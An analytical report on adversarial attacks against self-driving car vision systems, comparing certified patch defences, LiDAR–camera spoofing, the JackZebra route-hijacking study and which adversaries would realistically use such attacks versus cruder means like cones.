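Many certified defences take 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended network, according to *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to reduce it. The method processes the image once with layers whose results each depend on a small area, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. It then applies the masks to those results, using a much smaller second network. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network and certify over 18 percentage points more images than earlier fast defences, but fewer than PatchCleanser. A carmaker can also choose a slower version that certifies more images.

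*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks instead of two, and places them so that each possible patch position falls under several masks. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it certified a reported 75.5% of images against patches covering 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Accuracy on clean images was 84.5%, almost the same as without a defence.

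This result should be treated with caution because the method needs many more masks, although the paper says its computation grows with the number of masks rather than the square of that number. The paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for the settings in that test, more than the 666 combinations in the traffic-sign test.

CertMask's guarantee may also have a gap. If the answers differ between masks, CertMask looks for one that appears exactly as many times as there are masks covering each position (six here), and otherwise takes the majority. An attacker might design a patch that fails under one extra mask, so that the correct answer appears seven times and a wrong majority wins. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this. Unless CertMask's certification also rules it out, its percentages may not be comparable to PatchCleanser's.

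#### Defences without a guarantee

Most defences try to find and remove the patch, without proving that this will work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these and two certified defences against patches that hide people from 11 detectors. It measured average precision, which is 100% if a detector finds everyone and makes no false detections. The mean score was 30.7% without a defence and about 76% with each of the best three methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard.

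They differed far more in speed. NutNet was among the fastest, whereas PAD took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 60 km/h to travel half a kilometre. PAD also did less well on printed patches photographed with a phone, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, an error that would help the attacker if it happened in a car.

Some of these defences fail against an attacker who knows about them. Zheng and colleagues found that patches designed to get past SAC, the fastest defence, did so easily, while the slower PAD was hardly affected. On ordinary attacks, the two certified defences did worse than the best uncertified ones, with an average precision of about 69% compared with 87% on one detector. A carmaker may therefore have to choose between an uncertified defence that works better against known patches and a certified one that offers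 a guarantee against unknown patches.

Attackers can also use a more natural-looking patch, such as one that resembles a dog. The defences raised average precision by only a few points against two methods of this kind, and in some cases lowered it. But these patches were already weak, and the detectors scored over 70% against them without any defence. Natural-looking patches are much less effective, but software and people are less likely to notice them.

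### Deceiving the camera and LiDAR together

If a car requires its camera and LiDAR to agree, an attacker can try to give both the same false object. This requires LiDAR spoofing, in which a device sends laser pulses or electromagnetic interference to make the sensor record points where there is nothing. Spoofing can also remove real points. It leaves no object on the road, but its equipment is among the most expensive because it needs specialised electronics and a clear line of sight to a moving sensor.

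Khan and Hasan (*Cross-Modal Phantom*, 2026) studied an attack combining LiDAR spoofing with an infrared projection that only the camera would record. They built neither device, but simulated the attack by altering 400 recorded road scenes. They pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They ran the results through a detector based on PointPillars, a widely used network. The detector reported the false object with more than 50% confidence in 176 of the 200 scenes with a car and 166 of the 200 with a pedestrian, or 85.5% overall.

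This shows what might happen if both devices worked perfectly. The false objects were copies of real cars and pedestrians from other recordings, so the detector was largely working as designed. The study also didn't test the effect of falsifying only one sensor's data. PointPillars was originally designed for LiDAR alone, and the paper illustrates one success with only the LiDAR data before and after the change. The camera half of the attack may have added little, which would make the result better evidence about LiDAR spoofing than about coordinated attacks on both sensors.

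Coordination would still add several costs to a real attack on a car that checks both sensors:

- Equipment: a steerable infrared projector as well as the LiDAR spoofer, both within sight of the car.
- Knowledge: an estimate of how the car's camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other. Khan and Hasan call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need the network, but this information isn't normally public.
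- Timing: both signals have to arrive within the same cycle of the fusion software, typically within tens of milliseconds.
- Aim: at 30 metres, an error of one degree moves the false object half a metre sideways, about the width of a pedestrian. The attacker has to correct the aim continuously as the car approaches.

Bright sunlight would also weaken the infrared picture. Khan and Hasan leave the hardware to future work, so there is no price for it and no evidence that anyone can keep the two signals aligned on a moving car.

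Some attacks don't require the attacker to deceive every sensor. In the "frustum attack", described in Khan, Islam and Hasan's survey, the attacker adds false LiDAR points in the same line of sight as a real object. The camera's detection of that object then seems to support the false points, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive the camera.

Someone who only wants a car to brake could put a mannequin in the road. It would give the camera and LiDAR matching readings without any electronics, timing or knowledge of the car. With the coordinated attack, the false object can appear suddenly and leave nothing behind, but the attacker has to be nearby with two specialised devices.

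## Which attacks are realistic for which adversary?

An attack is realistic for an adversary who can carry it out and would gain something from it that an easier method, such as putting a mannequin in the road, wouldn't provide.

### The attacks side by side

In this table, M marks a measured result or reported price, C marks a claim the researchers made but didn't test, and I marks an inference from their results.

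| | Phantom | Projected computed pattern | Computed hiding patch | Printed false sign | Computed 3D object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Projector, a few hundred dollars (C) | Projector, $740 to $1,500 (M) | A print, about $50 for the licence-plate frame (M) | Paper or a board (I) | Industrial 3D printer at full size (C); no published price |
| Model knowledge | None (M) | Target network or a surrogate (M) | A surrogate, which rarely works on cars (M) | None, or a surrogate to disguise the sign (M) | Camera and LiDAR networks (M) |
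| Skill | Little (C) | Programming, colour calibration (I) | Programming (I) | Little, unless disguised (I) | Programming, 3D modelling, fabrication (I) |
| Preparation | A picture and a site (I) | Minutes of computing once the code works (M) | 27 to 63 minutes of computing once the code works (M) | Almost none, unless disguised (I) | Thousands of search rounds (C), then fabrication |
| Conditions | Best in the dark (M) | Dim light (M) | Works in daylight (M) | Works in daylight (M) | Real cone tested only at short range (M) |
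| Presence at the scene | Throughout, except with a drone or billboard (I) | Throughout, near the target (I) | Long enough to put it up (I) | Long enough to put it up (I) | Long enough to unload it in the road (I) |
| Evidence at the scene | None (C) | Little (I) | The print (I) | The sign (I) | The object (I) |
| Targets per deployment | Cars that pass while it is on (I) | The same, if it fools their network (I) | Every vulnerable car until someone removes it (I) | Most cars that read signs, until someone removes it (I) | Probably one (I) |
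| Best evidence on a commercial product | A Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a sign on a television (M) | Google Vision missed a stop sign (M); no car tested | Hid a stop sign from one car of four (M) | Two cars displayed disguised signs in 97% of drives (M) | None |

The measurements mostly concern what the network or the car does. The rows about presence, evidence and reach are almost entirely inferred, although these factors may matter most to an attacker who fears arrest. Researchers work on closed roads and car parks with permission, so they don't find out how long a person can stand beside a stop sign with a projector before somebody calls the police.

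### Scoring three attacks

The points-based example in ISO/SAE 21434 turns such costs into a total, and a low total means that the attack is easy. Breier and Hou reproduce the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
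| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |
| Feasibility by total | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low |

The scores below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably assign different ones. They assume a commercial car with a secret network, a projector on the ground and a cone that has to deceive both camera and LiDAR.

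| Factor | Projected phantom | Transferred hiding patch | White-box 3D object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1: finding a site and waiting for a dark evening | 4: rebuilding a published method and testing a few prints | 17: extracting the networks, running the search and making the object |
| Expertise | 0: anyone can show a picture | 6: the attacker has to rebuild the method from a paper | 8: reverse engineering, machine learning and fabrication |
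| Knowledge | 0: nothing about the model | 0: public surrogates | 7: the carmaker's networks |
| Window | 4: darkness, a suitable surface and somewhere to stand | 1: most signs are unguarded | 4: a gap in traffic, and a victim who arrives before someone clears the road |
| Equipment | 0: a shop-bought projector | 0: a computer and a printer | 4: a large 3D printer |
| Total | 5, high | 11, high | 40, very low |

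The phantom's rating is fairly secure. Kühr and colleagues classed its equipment as more specialised, but four extra points would only bring its total to 9, which would not change the rating. The object's rating is also secure, because its total would have to fall by 16 points for the rating to change.

The patch's rating is much less certain. It depends on the attacker finding a working pattern within a month, but 28 of the 30 combinations in the test on four commercial cars had no effect. If the attacker needs up to six months, elapsed time rises from 4 points to 17 and the total from 11 to 24, which is a low rating. The scale doesn't account for the chance that an attack fails, so the analyst has to decide whether to score the effort of an attempt or of a successful attack.

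#### If the model is public, or the attacker has months

| Situation | Phantom | Hiding patch | 3D object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model | 5, high | 11, high | 40, very low |
| Public model | 5, high | 8, high | 18, medium, or 31, very low |
| Secret model, elapsed time not counted | 4, high | 7, high | 23, low |

With a public model, the attacker can test a patch at home instead of printing it and driving past it, so a week might be enough. The 3D object no longer requires confidential information or reverse engineering. It scores 18 if the attacker can finish it in a month and 31 if the work takes up to six months, so its rating depends almost entirely on whether the time scale adds 4 points or 17.

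The last row leaves out elapsed time to represent an adversary who can easily wait months. The standard doesn't do this, but the calculation shows that even a patient adversary would still need several specialists, secret networks and a large printer for the object.

The projected phantom is the cheapest attack in every row of the table, but a patch could cost less per success against a public model because it keeps working after the attacker leaves.

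*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434 (2026)* describes an attack on a car's lane-keeping control, not its camera. The attack has a similar physical effect to the conventional version but needs less information, because it doesn't require a model. Needing less information lowers its score by 13 points, which raises its feasibility rating from low to high.

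#### Copying an attack

A later attacker may not have to repeat the original research. Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks on car hardware for a follower who copies a known method, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. In one of their examples, an attack that scores 27 points for the first attacker scores 11 for a follower with unlimited access to the hardware.

Once the researchers release their pictures, the score for the disguised signs that fooled two commercial cars could drop similarly, to perhaps 1 or 2 points for an attacker who copies them. The hiding patches are harder to copy, because a later attacker wouldn't know which car they fooled.

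#### Being noticed

The car standard has no factor for whether an attack is noticed. In the lane-keeping study, the standard calculation gave the new attack and the conventional ones the same maximum risk, although electronic monitors raised an alarm at most 2.4% of the time during the new attack and 66% to 100% of the time during the others. The study therefore added a separate measure of detection.

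In a German railway standard described in *Risk Assessment Graphs (2023)*, the analyst rates an attack's feasibility from the attacker's resources and knowledge, then subtracts a point if the attacker has to be on site, where somebody may discover them. A similar deduction would apply to an attack using a projector on a tripod. It would need to be larger for an attacker who stays for an hour than for one who puts up a sticker and leaves.

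A risk rating also depends on how severe the consequences would be. In the car standard's example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* reproduces, an attack with severe consequences gets a risk value of 5 if its feasibility is high and 2 if it is very low. A highly feasible attack with moderate consequences gets 3. An ordinary cone that immobilises a robotaxi could therefore get a higher risk value than a computed cone that could kill someone.

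### Why not just knock the sign over?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research (2018)* argues that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign has little reason to compute an adversarial example, because it's easier to knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs down.

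Breier and Hou give a formal version of this argument for attacks on car hardware. Let $C(P)$ be the set of harms that an attack $P$ can cause, and $\mathbf{v}(P)$ its levels on the five factors. Another attack $P'$ dominates $P$ if

$$C(P') \supseteq C(P) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{v}(P') \le \mathbf{v}(P)\ \text{in every factor.}$$

In other words, $P'$ can do at least as much harm and is no harder in any respect. Covering a stop sign with a bag might score $(0,0,0,1,0)$, in the order of the table above, while the transferred patch scores $(4,6,0,1,0)$. The bag can cause the same crash, so it dominates the patch. As long as an attacker can use the bag, the patch does not change the overall feasibility rating for that crash.

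A carmaker still has reason to address the problem. Breier and Hou distinguish dominance that the maker can remedy from dominance that it can't. A carmaker can't stop people from putting bags over signs, but it could store the positions of stop signs in the car's map. A car that stops whenever the map or the camera indicates a stop sign would withstand both the bag and the patch, at least where the map is up to date.

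#### Deniability, scale and selectivity

The definition of dominance covers harm and effort, but an attacker may also care how the harm appears to other people. The 2018 paper accepts that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and take longer to discover. Drivers will report a missing stop sign but may mistake a few stickers for graffiti. If a car then misses the stickered sign, investigators might blame its software.

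Being able to attack many signs is a weaker reason to compute a pattern. Printing a thousand copies costs little, but someone has to put each one up, just as someone would have to cover each sign with a bag. A printed pattern has more of an advantage if it stays up longer than a bag would, or if an advertiser distributes it unknowingly.

A patch also affects only vulnerable cars, whereas a bag hides the sign from everyone. That selectivity is useful to someone who wants one company's cars to look dangerous, but it is hard to control. An untested patch might affect a competitor's cars instead, or none at all.

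The argument that attackers would use cruder means is convincing for those who only want to cause a crash or a traffic jam. Most troublemakers don't need to hide the cause, but computed attacks are more useful to those who do.

### Pranksters and protesters

Ordinary objects suit protesters best. Protesters usually want people to notice the disruption, so they gain little from deniability. They also have little money or technical skill and probably want to avoid serious criminal charges.

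In San Francisco in July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A cone costs a few dollars and anyone can use it. It also works on a car that detects everything correctly, because the car is designed to stop when it can't confirm that driving is safe.

A man in Denver has used a similar method since Waymo opened its service there in September 2026. He stops his Toyota in front of a robotaxi, traps it with cones and throws eggs at it, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). The police attribute about 30 incidents to him (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*).

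The seven incidents in October cost Waymo roughly $2,000, or just under $300 each. The district attorney's office told the *Denver Post* that it didn't believe he had committed a crime because there was no damage, though it was still looking for a legal way to stop him. Prosecutors elsewhere may decide differently, but the case shows that a crude attack can carry little legal risk. A projected pedestrian that caused a crash would probably lead to much more serious charges.

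A protester can stop a robotaxi without even a cone. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* describes a man who trapped a robotaxi and its three passengers one night in January 2026. For six minutes he punched the windows and threatened to kill the passengers, and the car didn't move because it is programmed to stop when someone is very close.

A prankster might project a phantom image for the spectacle, or print a false sign because it's easy to make. Neither attack requires a computed pattern.

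### People avoiding a camera

Unlike the other adversaries, someone who wants to get past a surveillance camera or licence-plate reader controls the object in front of the camera. For the same reason, Breier and Hou give a car's owner an unlimited window of opportunity, which scores 0 points. This adversary can fit a printed frame around their own number plate or put on patterned clothing at home.

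The main difficulty for people who wear adversarial clothing is that they don't usually know which model the camera feeds. They also carry the evidence with them. Wei and colleagues list seven clothing designs from 2020 to 2022, all aimed at software that detects people. They find that physical attacks usually have to trade off effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions. A stronger pattern tends to be more conspicuous, which is a serious drawback when the wearer has to pass security guards.

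In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) raise two objections to a hat with a printed patch that interferes with face recognition. The patch was much less effective on models other than the one its designers used, and it could attract attention, because a strange printed sticker on someone's forehead suggests they are trying to hide their identity.

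A hood and a medical mask are cheaper and probably look less odd. They are less useful where guards insist on uncovered faces. Coloured light or a computed pattern could help there, but the guards might notice those too. An unattended camera gives the attacker more freedom, with or without a computed pattern.

A computed attack makes more sense for licence plates, because covering a plate is an obvious offence and adding a decorative frame may not be. The printed frame in the Texas study cut correct readings by about half. That could save a driver about half their tolls if nobody checks the failed readings by hand. But a driver trying to pass ten cameras unidentified would succeed only about once in 1,000 journeys, assuming each camera has an independent 50% chance of reading the plate.

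Lack of knowledge about the plate reader limits this attack more than money does. Unlike the Texas researchers, a driver facing a commercial reader has no copy of the model and can't easily test a frame, because a missing toll bill may be the only sign that the frame worked.

### Fraudsters and extortionists

A fraudster wants a method that pays reliably and is hard to trace. In one real case that Raff and colleagues review, criminals in China made $77 million. They stole people's photographs, used deepfakes (computer-generated videos of the victims' faces) to pass a government face-recognition check, and then submitted invoices under the stolen identities.

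The attackers needed a convincing imitation of a person, so their method was closer to a plain picture than to an adversarial patch. Raff and colleagues point out that the system could have used fingerprints or in-person registration instead. Face recognition can be a profitable target, but an attacker who has a victim's photograph may not need a pattern that exploits a particular network.

Someone who wants to stage a car crash for an insurance claim can brake suddenly in their own car, which is cheaper and more predictable than attacking another car's vision system to make it brake.

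To extort a robotaxi company, an attacker would need a threat they can repeat. Wan and colleagues compare attacks that leave self-driving cars stuck to attacks that make a website unavailable, and suggest that political or financial motives could drive both. They also name a rival company as a possible attacker. In the Waymo incident with the cones, the car asked for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. Stopping a car can therefore cost the company considerably more than the price of a cone.

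Small disruptions give an extortionist little leverage. At the average cost of the October incidents in Denver, an extortionist would need about 3,500 disruptions to cost Waymo $1 million, and each one would put somebody at risk of arrest. A single serious crash would damage a company's reputation far more, but if someone died, the extortionist would face a homicide investigation.

Software attacks avoid much of this exposure. Raff and colleagues note that criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, because attacking machine-learning models takes more effort and brings less benefit. Criminals can also attack the computers of carmakers and robotaxi companies from another country.

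### Someone after a particular victim

An attacker with one victim needs the attack to work on a particular vehicle at a particular time and gains nothing from affecting thousands of cars. The attack may have to work on the first attempt, so renting the same car model for tests beforehand makes sense.

An attacker who wants to make one particular car brake would do best to project a phantom on a quiet road, because they can switch it on just for that car. A projected computed pattern could in principle hide a stop sign just as selectively. In both cases, the driver may take control of the car.

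#### Taking the car somewhere else

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, consider an attacker who wants the car to arrive safely at the wrong place. The victim might be a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, a cash transport or someone politically important. A crash would defeat the purpose, and obvious swerving could alert the passenger.

JackZebra uses a second car, driving in front of the victim, with a large screen on its rear. The screen shows patterns that a computer prepared before the drive, each meant to make the victim's driving network steer in a certain way. A rear camera on the attacker's car records how the victim's car responds. If it doesn't turn enough, the software switches to a pattern with a stronger effect.

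The patterns have to work in changing surroundings, so the search takes the form

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\;\mathcal{L}\big(y^*,\,f(\tilde V,\tilde S)\big) .$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern on the screen, $f$ is the driving network and $y^*$ is the path the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network outputs that path. $\tilde V$ is the camera image with the pattern in it, and $\tilde S$ is the other information the network receives, such as navigation commands. The computer changes the background by $\delta_b$ and the navigation signals by $\delta_s$, within limits, to make the pattern fail, then adjusts the pattern to withstand those changes. This method optimizes the pattern for the worst case, whereas expectation over transformation optimizes it for the average case.

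In the CARLA simulator, the system took the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. On one route, the victim followed the attacker's route completely in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and lighting. Two of the exceptions had heavy rain, and in the third the low sun reflected off the attacker's car.

A defence that blurs image regions with sharp changes in brightness reduced the number of successful attacks on 14 short routes from 13 to nine. This drop overstates the protection, because in four of the five failed attacks the victim had already completed 98% to 99% of the route. A passenger would end up almost as far from their destination as after a successful attack.

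The physical evidence is much more limited. Sun and colleagues placed a phone displaying the patterns in front of a DonkeyCar, a small hobby robot car that they had programmed to drive straight. In one setting, the patterns turned its steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and 13.1 degrees to the right. This shows some control over steering, but it does not show that an attacker could direct a car through traffic.

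The system also depends on knowledge that a real attacker might not have. The main tests used open research models. Sun and colleagues say that an attacker can obtain a driving network's weights from the car's make and model, but an attacker who knows the make and model may still not have the software. Their black-box test covered only four routes and used closely related versions of one network, so it provides little evidence that the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar commercial system.

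The attacker's car would need to stay directly in front of the victim for much of the journey, and other drivers could record its number plate. A robotaxi company that tracks its fleet might notice a car leaving its route before the passenger does. A robber doesn't need to choose the destination if they can trap the car by standing beside it, as the man did in January 2026.

JackZebra makes more sense for a covert abduction, or for diverting valuable cargo to waiting accomplices. Its advantage over a roadblock is that it changes the vehicle's route quietly. Few criminals would have both a reason to pay for such an attack and the skill to build it.

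### Well-funded groups and states

A state agency can buy the same model of car that its target drives, employ several specialists and spend months on testing. It can therefore produce a white-box 3D object or a carefully tested hiding patch. The hardest requirements to meet are secrecy and predictable results, since a failed attempt could expose the operation.

This adversary also benefits most from deniability. It could kill someone in a crash that looks like a software error, or use such a crash to discredit a company or a country's car industry. A patch that resembles graffiti suits this purpose better than a weighted cone in the middle of the road. If the goal is only to disrupt a city, the adversary could block robotaxis outside fire stations, a location that Wan and colleagues mention, without computing a pattern.

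A state also has more alternatives than anyone else. To obtain a carmaker's neural network, it may have to break into the company's systems or bribe an employee. The same access might let it alter the software directly or follow the victim's movements. Raff and colleagues argue that, for machine learning generally, the security failures that make an attack more likely, such as stolen data, also make many of these attacks unnecessary.

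They nevertheless advise governments and their suppliers to treat attacks on machine learning as a special risk, because states have the resources to try several approaches at once. They give similar advice to banks, where a successful attack pays well, and to companies whose models other businesses build into their products. A supplier of driver-assistance software could be one of these companies, since one weakness in its network might affect several makes of car.

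### Has anyone used these attacks outside research?

Press reports and police records show that people have used cones and their own bodies against robotaxis. There is much less evidence of attacks with phantoms or computed patterns.

In 2023, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. None involved a vehicle's vision system. The Chinese tax fraud was the only case in which criminals stole money. The others included academic experiments and weaknesses that researchers had reported to the affected companies.

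*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems (2023)* describes a similar finding by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry and couldn't identify a real attacker who had used gradients to compute an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS (2026)* makes the same point about network intrusion detection software. Attackers in that field can often use simple changes that require no model, as with the bag over the stop sign.

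This evidence does not rule out that somebody had attacked a car's vision system with a phantom or a patch by late 2026. The reviews of cases date from 2023, the newer paper concerns network security, and none of them examined crash records. Catalogues also contain only incidents that somebody recognised and disclosed.

A successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake by the vision system. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. There is no reason to think that attacks caused them, but an investigator examining a car that braked for no apparent reason might not look for a projector that had been removed hours earlier. A sticker is easier to find, so a lack of known cases would be better evidence that sticker attacks aren't happening than that projection attacks aren't.

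If each attack independently has a probability $d$ of becoming public, the chance that $n$ attacks all stay unknown is $(1-d)^n$. With $d = 10\%$, that chance is 35% for ten attacks but only about 0.5% for 50. A lack of known cases would therefore be good evidence against widespread use but weak evidence against a few targeted attacks. Nobody knows the real value of $d$, and it is probably lowest for the states and professional criminals who could carry out the most expensive attacks.

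The frequency of attacks also affects whether carmakers should accept a less accurate network in return for protection. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a hardened one whose accuracy is lower by $z$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the hardened model errs no more often on attacks than on normal inputs. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_n$ the cost of a normal error and $c_a$ the cost of an error caused by an attack, the two models cost the same when

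$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c_n}{c_a}\cdot\frac{z}{A-z} .$$

The mask-based defence for traffic signs lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%. Even if an error caused by an attack were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, attackers would have to target about one sign in 1,700 before the defence prevented more harm than it caused. This estimate ignores the cost of training and assumes the defence works better than it did in tests. Attacks on real signs are almost certainly much rarer than that, so carmakers have more reason to adopt defences that reduce accuracy only slightly, such as a check for projections or a map of known stop signs.
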